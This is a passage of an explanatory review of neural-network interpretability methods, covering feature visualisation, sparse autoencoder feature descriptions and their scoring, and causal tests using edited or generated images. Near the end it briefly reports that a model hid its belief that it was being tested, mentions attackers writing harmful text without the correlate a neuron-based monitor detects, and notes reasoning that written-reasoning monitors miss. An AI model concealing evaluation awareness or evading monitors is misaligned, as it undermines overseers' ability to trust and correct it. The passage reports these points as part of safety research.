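The theorem also measures a rule by its largest error on any possible input, so a rule that was right about every photograph but badly wrong about one pattern of noise would count as a failure. That standard is too strict for an auditor who wants to know how a classifier will behave in a clinic.

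The theorem is not a reason to prefer photographs either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share the same five or ten most activating images and still differ greatly on images close to these. No finite set of measurements, including measurements from interventions, constrains what an unrestricted function does on other inputs. This limit applies to every experiment on a neural network, so it does not by itself make a method useless.

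More measurements can still rule out particular alternatives. A blank picture would separate the red and green units, because $f$ would be 0 and $g$ would be 1. Hesse and colleagues give the example of a small hand-built network, whose mechanism is known: one output subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion. The most activating patch shows only left-to-right motion, which is half of the mechanism. The least activating patch shows right-to-left motion, and its negative activation shows that this motion suppresses the output.

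We don't know how often trained units resemble the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the counterexamples are so simple that training could easily produce them, but they don't establish how likely this is. They did test one prediction of their theory, that units which behave more like linear functions should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started gradient ascent from highly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned from step to step. They compared this with people's scores for the same units in an earlier experiment.

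People had done better on units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps (correlation −0.36). Later steps added little, and a measure of how far the whole path strayed from a straight line was uncorrelated with performance (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary, which seems right because only one of the two measures correlated with performance.

Synthesised images can also give the right answer, though they don't guarantee it. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity. When the target was the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, the images looked like faces in run after run, though the one with the highest activation wasn't clearly the most face-like. It is easier to see a face when you expect one, but this is still a success.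 The paper warns that such images go beyond anything in nature, so they may reflect quirks of the model instead of what the brain region encodes.

### The dog-fur unit

Unit 143 of InceptionV1, the dog-fur unit from *Feature Visualization*, shows how a researcher can correct a misleading image. Its first image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes, although no learned prior could have added them.

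The eyes may have raised the activation, which would make them a cause, though not a necessary one. Or they may have been a by-product of the search that had no effect on the activation. Painting them out and measuring the activation again would have settled this, but the article doesn't report such a test. In either case, "top of a dog's head" was too narrow a label.

The authors found this out by optimising several images together and adding a diversity term, which rewards the images for differing from one another. Let $h_{ip}(x)$ be the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$ for an image $x$. For each image $x_a$, the computer makes a table of how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

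$$(G_a)_{ij} = \sum_p h_{ip}(x_a)\,h_{jp}(x_a)$$

It then treats each table as a long list of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are:

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\|G_a\|\,\|G_b\|}$$

The search maximises the diversity term $C$ together with the unit's activation. Suppose there are only two channels, one for fur and one for eyes, and two images both have fur at ten positions and eyes at two of these. Their similarity is 1. Removing the eyes from the second image lowers the similarity to 0.94. Removing only the fur lowers it to 0.19, but a unit that responds to fur then loses most of its activation. So as long as $C$ doesn't have too much weight, the search will vary the eyes and keep the fur.

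This is roughly what happened with unit 143, where the eyes disappeared from some of the new images but the fur remained. Of the dataset examples that supported this, a spoon was particularly helpful because it had the texture of fur but no other features of a dog.

The diversity term isn't a reliable test by itself, because it adds unrelated things and may also make the images differ in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, we might want one picture of a football and another of a golf ball, but the formula doesn't require the images to differ in that way. The dataset examples were useful here because they came from a separate source and so could have contradicted the idea about fur.

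### Exploring and confirming

Anyone auditing a network that someone else trained has even more reason for caution. Geirhos and colleagues made the visualisations of InceptionV1's output units show arbitrary pictures, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Other researchers have also manipulated dataset examples.

Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them, and always to combine it with other methods, including dataset examples. They add that even this combination may be unreliable. An image of fur is a good reason to suspect that a unit responds to fur, but confirming this requires a test that could show the hypothesis is wrong.

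## Do sparse autoencoder features and written descriptions avoid the problem?

A computer can't adjust a sentence in tiny steps as it adjusts pixels, because no word lies halfway between "fur" and "fun". Researchers who study language models have therefore relied mainly on dataset examples, which they usually have another language model summarise in writing. Many have also moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features. Neither change involves an intervention, so a description can still name a correlate. But researchers can use a description to make predictions about new inputs, then score those predictions.

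### From activations to a sentence

Let $h$ be a layer's activations for one word of a text or one patch of an image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, write a sparse autoencoder as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d)), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z - b_h$$

Here $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

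$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is large when the rebuilt activations $\hat{h}$ differ from the real ones. The second grows with the sum of the feature activations, so most of them end up at zero.

This penalty can cause a single feature to combine a cause with its correlate. Suppose a layer represents a dog's snout by one direction of length 1 and the rest of the face by another at right angles to it. If each has its own feature, the penalty for a picture of a dog is $2\lambda$. A single feature that points between the two directions rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. If snouts and faces nearly always occur together, training favours the merged feature. Both would then cause the feature to activate, and testing it alone would not reveal that the network represents them separately. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features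 in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stylised analysis with a related result, that the sparsity penalty may preserve a simple, stable correlate of a behaviour and suppress the more varied content of the behaviour itself.

After training an autoencoder, researchers collect text that activates a feature and ask a language model to describe what the passages share. They then give the description to another language model, which predicts the feature's activations on new text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) trace this procedure to 2023 work on neurons by Bills and colleagues and call it standard for features too. For their own examples, they search 2 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and extract a passage around each token that activates the feature, with ten tokens on either side. They keep the ten passages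 with the highest activations and add five more, sampled with a preference for high activations.

A common score is the correlation between the actual activations $a_i$ and the predicted ones $c_i$ over $N$ inputs:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. Perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

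### A high score for the wrong description

Suppose a feature responds only to the word "wait", which some language models write when they are about to check a step in their reasoning. In a collection of 100,000 passages, 200 contain the word. Of these, 190 show reasoning and 10 are about other things, such as trains. Another 10 passages show reasoning without the word. The 15 passages in the prompt will mostly or entirely show reasoning, so the language model will probably describe the feature as "step-by-step reasoning".

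This description has a correlation of 0.95 with the activations, while "the word 'wait'" has a correlation of 1. A few mistakes by the predicting model could easily give this description the higher score, since the model may recognise reasoning more easily than the exact trigger. A description can also capture a theme that exists only in the dataset the examples came from, as in the BERT illusion.

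Ma, Liang and colleagues raise this concern about features that researchers have labelled "reasoning". They propose inserting suspected trigger words into other text and having a language model look for counterexamples.

High scores aren't good evidence that the autoencoder has found meaningful features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with three partly random baselines. One fixes the features' directions at random, another fixes the encoder, which determines when each feature activates, at random, and the third lets the directions move only slightly from their random starting points. The interpretability score was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders.

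This echoes the finding that people see patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT. The descriptions may still be right, because even a random direction may respond to something a person can name. But a clear description is weaker evidence that the feature is a natural part of the model. Other measures of autoencoder quality have problems too. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a standard set of these measures and recommended dropping two, including one meant to measure how well an autoencoder helps to remove spurious correlations.

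### Where a feature activates and what activates it

In images, a feature may also activate at a place that doesn't contain the cause. A vision transformer computes a list of activations for each patch of an image. In every layer, a step called self-attention updates each patch's list with information from the other patches. After many layers, the activations for a patch of floor may mostly represent something elsewhere in the image.

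Han and colleagues studied this in the image half of CLIP, a large vision transformer called ViT-L/14. They trained an autoencoder for each layer on 500 million patches from ImageNet. Labelling a feature from the patches where it is most active works if those patches show what the feature responds to, as they did for a human face feature. But for some features, the most active patches were scattered across the image and had nothing obvious in common.

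One such feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. Their method traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that the feature activates only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. Another feature, which looked like an open-mouth detector, responded to a roaring face and needed eyes and a nose as well as the mouth.

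The method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), gives every patch $p$ of an image $I$ a score for its contribution to the activation of feature $k$:

$$\mathrm{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\; A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\}$$

ERF stands for effective receptive field, the part of the image that drives the activation. Han and colleagues mainly use AttnLRP to calculate the scores $A$. Like the method used for VITAL's relevance scores, AttnLRP passes the activation back through the layers and divides it among the numbers in earlier layers. For example, if an activation of 8 is the sum of $2 \times 3$ and $1 \times 2$, the first input receives 6 and the second receives 2. AttnLRP has additional rules for self-attention, where the weights depend on the image.

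These scores come from rules for dividing credit, so they need a check. Han and colleagues used an insertion test, which adds patches of the original image to a blank one in order of their scores and measures how much of the activation has returned after each addition. The area under the resulting curve is larger if the important patches come early.

Suppose an image has four patches and the feature activates only when two of them, the pills and the face, are present. If a method ranks these two first, the activation after each patch is added is 0, 1, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75. If it ranks the floor first and the face last, the activation is 0, 0, 0 and 1, which averages 0.25.

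Across the layers, CaFE recovered the activations much faster than a ranking by where the feature was most active. It was modestly better even for features that activate in the expected place. AttnLRP also did better than integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients as a way of calculating the scores.

The researchers also checked the first 100 features in each layer and marked those whose most active patches didn't match the effective receptive field. Such features were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. Many in later layers stood for abstract or composite things, such as "knight in armour" or "three". A person made these judgements by eye, so the 14% is rough, but it suggests that labelling by location is usually adequate and sometimes badly wrong.

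The insertion test is an intervention, so it provides stronger evidence than a list of top images. But it inserts whole patches, so it can't separate an eye from fur in the same patch. A few patches on a blank background are also unlike any photograph, so the feature may respond to them for unusual reasons. The claim about "Despair" would be more convincing with tests on pictures of pills beside a smiling face and of a frowning face without pills, but Han and colleagues don't describe either test.

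### Scores that miss a bad description

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, puts the scoring methods of 19 earlier studies into one framework. Each method compares a unit's activation on each input with how much the description applies to that input. The methods differ in how they calculate a score from these two sets of values, and the researchers examined 18 ways of doing so.

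Oikarinen and colleagues used two simple tests on units for which they knew a good description. The missing labels test makes the description too narrow by removing the label from a random half of the inputs it applies to. The extra labels test makes it too broad by labelling random extra inputs until it applies to twice as many. A useful score should fall in both cases. They counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in each test. They ran the tests on image and language models in eight settings, and on simulated units that matched a description perfectly.

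Most of the scores failed. To see why, suppose a unit is active on 200 of 100,000 inputs. The correct description applies to exactly those 200, so it gets 1 on every score below. A narrow description applies to only 100 of them, and a broad one applies to all 200 and to 200 other inputs. The last two columns show how often each score fell in the tests on real units.

| Score | Narrow description | Broad description | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
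|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.998 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.999 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Intersection over union | 0.5 | 0.5 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the description, so like ratings of a unit's top images, it fails to detect descriptions that are too broad. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit, so it fails to detect descriptions that are too narrow. Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the description and the unit agree. For a rare feature, accuracy is close to 1 whatever the description, because nearly all inputs neither fit the description nor activate the feature. AUC, the chance that the description ranks a random activating input above a random inactive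 one, has a similar problem with broad descriptions.

Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. It passed both tests, as did correlation, F1, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

A good scoring method can still fail because of how researchers choose inputs. Bills and colleagues, and some of the best-known studies of sparse autoencoders, used a sample in which half of the inputs came from those that activate the unit most and half were random. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated correlation on such a sample, the correlation fell for only 60.3% of units in the extra labels test. In the example above, 25 random inputs have only about a 5% chance of including any of the 200 inputs that the broad description wrongly covers, so the sample will usually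 give the broad description the same score as the correct one.

Scoring with generated inputs has the opposite bias. A researcher might ask an image generator for dogs and for beaches, then check whether the unit responds more to the dogs. But some of the beach pictures may contain unlabelled dogs, which make it hard to detect a description that is too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat a spurious correlation as a case of an overly broad description, because some inputs fit the description without activating the unit. This works for the "wait" feature only if the collection contains enough passages of reasoning without the word. If there are just a few, even a score that passes both sanity checks hardly changes. The checks also change labels at random, whereas a correlate covers nearly the same inputs as the cause, so a score can pass them easily and still give the correlate 0.95.

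### Asking people about ordinary inputs

Human raters can avoid some of the errors of automated predictions, but they make others. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues asked people whether a description fitted images from across a unit's whole activation range, then estimated how well the description correlated with the unit's activation. Online raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If 2 images in 1,000 contain a lizard, a single rater with that error rate will wrongly report a lizard in about 130 of the others.

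The researchers dealt with this by using Bayes' rule to combine the answers. Suppose that they assume in advance that 1% of images contain the thing described, and that each rater independently makes mistakes 13% of the time. If all three raters of an image see a lizard, the probability that it contains one is

$$\frac{0.87^3 \times 0.01}{0.87^3 \times 0.01 + 0.13^3 \times 0.99} \approx 0.75$$

If only two of the three raters see a lizard, the probability that the image shows one is about 0.06, although a majority vote would count it as a lizard. This way of combining ratings reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many ratings. Using a model that predicts whether a description fits to help choose the images reduced the number needed by another factor of about 30.

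In the main study, Linear Explanations produced the best descriptions. It describes a unit by a weighted list such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", and it beat recent methods that use language models to describe the images that activate a unit most. Two of the study's authors had developed it, but the result makes sense because a weighted list can cover more than the top of a unit's activation range.

All the images in this study were ordinary photographs, so the ratings still can't separate a dog's snout from the face around it.

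### What a statistical guarantee covers

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) proves guarantees for methods that choose the best description from a fixed list. Such a method calculates how similar each description is to the unit on a sample of images and picks the most similar one. The theorem limits how far this similarity can differ from the similarity over all images of the same kind. It assumes that the list is finite and that the images are independent random draws.

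If similarity means accuracy, there are $|C|$ descriptions and $n$ images, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every estimate is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. With 1,000 descriptions, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, $r$ is about 0.023. The chosen description is then at most $2r$, or 0.046, less accurate than the best one on the list.

For intersection over union, $n$ counts only the images that fit the description or activate the unit. With 50 such images, $r$ rises to 0.33 and the guarantee is almost useless. A large collection may therefore still be too small for a rare feature.

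Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a description is. They resample the original images with replacement 100 times, choose a description for each sample, and collect the most frequent descriptions until these account for at least 95 of the runs. With ResNet-50, the labels from Network Dissection were more stable and concrete than those from CLIP-Dissect, which matches units to words using CLIP and sometimes produced labels such as "bibliographic".

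A second theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the desired description. It assumes that the desired description is on the list and is more similar to the unit than any other description is, by a fixed margin. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse the same images, so an unrepresentative collection could skew every run in the same way.

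These guarantees concern agreement on a distribution of images and don't establish what causes the activation. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a pneumonia classifier that seems to detect cloudy areas in the lungs but responds to a hospital's markings on the X-ray. If the markings usually appear on X-rays of cloudy lungs, and the list contains "lung opacity" but nothing about markings, "lung opacity" may be the best description available. More X-rays from the same hospital will then make the method more likely to choose it.

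### Similar text that leaves a feature inactive

A collection of real text is also limited to what people happened to write. Tian and colleagues therefore showed a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. For example, a sensitive feature whose examples are all about watermelons should also activate on a new sentence about a watermelon-eating competition.

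They deliberately left out written descriptions. In early trials, adding a description made the new text less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general and imprecise. Because no description was used, bad wording can't explain a low score.

The main experiment used an autoencoder with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. The researchers sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They excluded the others because they activated too rarely or because they often stopped activating when the passages were shortened. Most of the remaining features were quite sensitive. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

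To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood what the examples shared, people compared passages with a feature's real examples, without knowing whether each passage had activated the feature. They rated 79% of the 62 passages that had failed to activate it as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. So for some features, people can see a clear theme in the examples, agree that a new passage shares it, and still be wrong about whether the passage activates the feature.

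A low sensitivity score could mean that the theme is a correlate, or that it is only part of the cause, as when a feature needs both a frown and spilled pills. It could also result from absorption, a problem in sparse autoencoders in which a general feature, such as "maths", fails to activate because a more specific one, such as "algebra", activates instead. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

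Larger autoencoders were less sensitive on average. For Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The decline also appeared in smaller autoencoders of seven different designs. The tests excluded many features, including 79% of those in the largest autoencoders, so the figures apply mainly to fairly common features that don't need much context.

A high sensitivity is less informative about causes than a low one. If the "wait" feature's examples are all pieces of reasoning, a language model that imitates them will probably write both reasoning and "wait". The feature will activate every time, and the researcher still won't know which of the two causes it to activate.

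### Choosing text that could refute a description

Testing the "wait" feature requires passages that contain reasoning but not the word "wait". Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for such cases by searching for sentences that are similar to a feature's examples but don't activate it. They argue that existing descriptions are often too broad and overlook features that respond to several things, and they find that these sentences are more effective for refuting wrong descriptions.

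The choice of inactive passages can matter a great deal. Suppose we test the description "step-by-step reasoning" on 20 passages that activate the feature and 20 that don't. If the inactive passages are random, they will probably be about football, recipes and so on, and the description will correctly exclude them all. If 10 are random and the other 10 are the pieces of reasoning without "wait", the description will wrongly include those 10, and someone can revise it to mention the word.

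Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also replace the usual single phrase with a structured description made of components. This should help with features that have more than one meaning, such as one that responds to "wait" and also to something unrelated. But close negatives still come from searching existing text. If every similar passage contains the word, the search finds no close negatives, and a researcher has to edit a passage instead. Some newer description methods include this editing as part of writing the description.

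Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, criticise descriptions based on observed behaviour as superficial and use no examples when writing theirs. They insert a feature's decoder direction, the pattern that the feature adds to the rebuilt activations, into a language model they trained to describe such directions. This works on features that weren't in the training set and, with a small adapter, on features from other models. However, the encoder determines when a feature activates, so a description based on the decoder direction may be a good account of the feature's content and still be wrong about what activates it.

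Researchers can also confuse correlates with causes when they choose features to change a model's behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that a feature's association with an output on natural text does not, in general, determine how changing the feature affects that output. This is because two functions can agree on every natural input but respond differently to changes in a direction in which natural inputs never vary.

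In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature with the strongest statistical association hardly changed that probability, but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They selected this example afterwards, but association also predicted effects poorly in their overall results. For single features whose removal had some effect, predictions from association got the direction of the effect right only 17% to 35% of the time, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from the model's gradient.

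### Turning activity into text at the end of 2026

Researchers now disagree about whether they need sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons can be understood without one and that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence of polysemantic units. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using their top passages, written descriptions and effects on the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

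A monitor may be able to use a neuron without knowing what causes it to fire. A neuron that responds to a correlate of harmful text will still detect such text as long as the two occur together. It will fail if someone writes harmful text without the correlate, as an attacker would try to do.

Anthropic has also developed a way to describe a whole set of activations at once, without dividing it into features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer (AV) turns the activations $h$ into a text, and the reconstructor (AR) tries to recover the activations from the text alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which we can write as

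$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\|^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this doesn't directly reward explanations for being faithful. The explanations may include correlates here too. Suppose the activations represent a hospital, and the training text nearly always mentions nurses alongside hospitals. The verbalizer could write "a nurse in a hospital" with almost no increase in reconstruction error, because the reconstructor would have learned to produce the same activations from that phrase.

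On the researchers' tests, the texts did become more informative during training. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the texts helped the model's auditors find cases in which it believed that someone was testing it but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt.

In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain every mechanism in a model and towards safety work that could have an effect within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning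 may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

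## How can a suspected cause be tested?

Lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so photographs, synthesised images and written descriptions may not show whether the mower or the grass activates a unit. To find out, a researcher needs pictures of one without the other.

### Four pictures

The researcher can edit the mower out of a photograph and keep the lawn, find a different photograph of a lawn with no mower, or show a mower somewhere unusual, such as on a concrete floor. The first two tests both show grass without a mower, but both are worth doing. Editing keeps most other things the same but may leave traces, which a separate photograph avoids, though it differs from the original in many other ways.

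A picture of bare concrete completes a two-by-two table. The activations here are invented:

| | On grass | On concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Mower | 10 | 9 |
| No mower | 1 | 0 |

The mower raises the activation by 9 on either surface, while the grass raises it by 1, so the mower is the main cause. The grass may be a weak cause, or the difference of 1 may be due to chance in these four pictures. The researcher would need many pictures of each kind to tell.

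Other results would point to other explanations. These activations are also invented:

| Explanation | Mower on grass | Mower on concrete | Grass only | Concrete only | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mower is a cause, the grass a correlate | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The grass is a cause, the mower a correlate | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Each contributes | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The unit needs both together | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
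| Either is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| The cause is something else in all four pictures | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The activation for a mower on grass is the same in every row, and this is the only combination that the unit's top photographs show. The last column measures whether the effect of the mower depends on the grass:

$$I = a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{mower}} - a_{\text{grass}} + a_{\text{neither}}$$

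It is zero when the two effects simply add up, positive when each needs the other, and negative when either can replace the other.

Removing the mower from a photograph compares only "mower on grass" with "grass only". The activation falls from 10 to 0 whether the mower is the only cause or the unit needs both the mower and the grass. If either one is enough, the activation stays at 10 and the mower looks irrelevant, although a mower on concrete would activate the unit fully. A removal test can therefore overstate or understate an object's effect. Han and colleagues report that the "Despair" feature needs both spilled pills and a frowning face, so it is a good candidate for testing with both present, each alone, and neither.

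A threshold inside the network can also make two separate contributions look like a combination. Suppose a mower and grass each add 6 to a unit's input, and the unit then subtracts 7 and replaces negative results with zero. The activation is 5 when both are present and 0 otherwise, which suggests that the unit needs both. Before the replacement, the values are 5 with both, −1 with either one alone and −7 with neither, so $I$ is zero. These values show that the mower and the grass each contribute, but that neither is enough on its own to pass the threshold.

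### Removing an object by machine

Editing photographs by hand is slow, but image-editing models can now do it from a written instruction. *LINE* includes such a test on a ResNet-50 that classifies scenes. The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a unit, used the editing model Qwen-Image-Edit to remove the object in the unit's description, and measured the activation again.

Removing a volcano from an image lowered one unit's activation to almost zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. Removing or altering a barometer reduced the activation of a third. These are individual examples, and the researchers don't give an average drop over many units.

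The edited pictures show that the editing model sometimes left part of the object in place or changed something unrelated. For one unit, the edits mostly worked, but one of the six raised the activation. Some edited pictures also had a different resolution from the originals, and the researchers found by editing more pictures that this alone could lower the activation. They conclude that someone still has to inspect the pictures, because a surprising result may come from a wrong description or a bad edit.

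A control edit would help to separate the effect of removing an object from the effect of the editing itself. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on the original photograph and falls to 2 when the editor removes the train. If it falls to 7 when the editor instead removes a bench that has nothing to do with the unit, then about 3 of the 8 points lost by removing the train probably come from the editing. The researchers don't report a control like this.

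Removing an object from an image, even perfectly, tests only the object as a whole. Removing a steam train also removes its smoke, so a unit that responds to smoke would pass a test for "steam train". The next edit should remove the smoke and leave the train. Like any learned prior, the editing model will also fill the gap left by a removed train with something plausible, such as empty rails, so the change in activation is the effect of replacing a train with rails.

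### Building pictures from a hypothesis

Another approach is to draw new pictures of the suspected cause. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this in three stages. They first select units with a clear preference, meaning that the 99th percentile of the unit's activations is at least ten times the median. They then crop the unit's top 20 photographs to the most active region, group similar crops, and use CLIP to pick the two phrases from a fixed list that best match each group. Finally, an image generator draws pictures from each phrase. With $T$ for the activation that only 1% of ordinary photographs exceed, the activation rate over $n$ generated pictures is

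$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{a(x_i) > T\}$$

which is just the share of pictures that activate the unit as strongly as its top 1% of photographs do.

For unit 162 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, the top photographs suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The photographs alone gave no reason to prefer either phrase, but the activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat.

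However, 0.26 is 26 times the rate for ordinary photographs. The beards may be a weak cause, or the generator may often have given bearded dogs curly coats. The winning phrase has the same problem. A generator asked for a curly dense coat will probably draw a whole dog, so the test repeats the combination already in the photographs. A curly sheepskin rug and a poodle with its coat clipped short would test the coat separately from the dog. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's training data may influence the pictures.

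Verification raised the average activation rate on ResNet-50 from 72.9% to the headline figure of 86.3% by discarding every phrase that scored below the initial average and then recalculating the average. If four phrases score 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%, their average is 55%, and dropping the lower two raises it to 85% without improving any description. The filter is still useful because it removes phrases that don't activate the unit. But the initial 72.9% is a fairer figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 57.9%, though it too is raised by leaving out units with no clear preference.

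The generator can also fail to produce the pictures required for the test. The average rate was 75.5% for a network trained on satellite images and 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes, and the generated pictures differed visibly from real aerial photographs in perspective and texture. A low rate may therefore mean that the hypothesis was correct but the generator depicted it poorly.

LINE also uses generated pictures to search for a description. A language model is given the phrases tried so far and their scores, and produces a new phrase. An image generator then produces five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures is the phrase's score. For one unit, the early phrases included "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round, the language model produced "weightlifting", which scored 1.46.

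Weights alone don't seem to explain the unit, since pictures of dumbbells and barbells scored less than half as high as weightlifting. The rest of the score could come from a person's posture or from the gym. The obvious next pictures to test would be an empty gym and a person in the same posture with nothing to lift. But the search looks for higher scores, and these pictures might well score lower, so nothing directs it to try them.

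A high score also doesn't mean that the description covers most of what the unit does. In LINE's main tests, a picture generated from the description activated the unit more than a random photograph did about 95% of the time. But across ordinary photographs, the unit's activation correlated only weakly with how well the photograph matched the description. The correlation averaged about 0.05, slightly higher than for competing methods. It may be low partly because the network that judged the matches did so poorly.

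### The curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is still the most thorough attempt to establish what causes a unit to activate. It studies ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 and argues that each detects curves of a particular orientation. It treats three claims separately: that curves cause the neurons to activate, that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and that they respond to nothing else important.

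The researchers began with synthesised images, which still showed curves when they added a diversity term. They then looked at photographs from across the whole range of one neuron's activations. The strongest activations came from clear curves, and weaker ones came from flat or slightly rotated curves. Photographs that gave the neuron a value near zero, measured before the network removes negative values, showed mostly straight lines, and those that gave the most negative values showed curves facing the wrong way.

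Many of the top photographs for one neuron showed clocks, so someone could easily have called it a clock neuron. The researchers checked by calculating what each neuron in the previous layer contributed to its input. This calculation is exact for a single layer because the input is a weighted sum, and each contribution is an activation multiplied by a weight. Pictures made from these contributions showed curves. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the labels matched the activations well. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation over the dataset. Many of the other images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but a second cause could still explain some of the remaining activation.

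The drawn curves are the most direct test, because they show the suspected cause without a clock or any other object. The researchers varied the orientation and radius and recorded the activation for each combination. Some simple drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The researchers also drew angles to check whether any shape with the right orientation would activate the neurons as strongly. Angles produced weaker activations, which grew as the corners became rounder.

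When real photographs were rotated, one neuron's activation fell as that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. Rotation keeps the same objects in the picture and changes only their orientation, so this result is hard to explain if the neurons detect objects.

Olah and colleagues also summarise evidence from the network's weights. Simpler curve detectors in the previous layer connect to each curve neuron with positive weights arranged along a curve. In the next layer, the curve neurons feed into detectors for circles, spirals and other curved shapes. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then set the weights of a small network by hand, using only their account of how the original neurons work. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the originals do, across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test, because a hand-built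 network won't reproduce the responses if the account leaves out something important for those drawings. It is weaker evidence about photographs, where other things could matter.

These tests are convincing together because they have different weaknesses. Clocks in the photographs could mislead someone looking at them, but the drawings contain no clocks and the weights contain no pictures. By contrast, a description written from a list of top photographs shares the list's correlates, so agreement between the two adds very little evidence.

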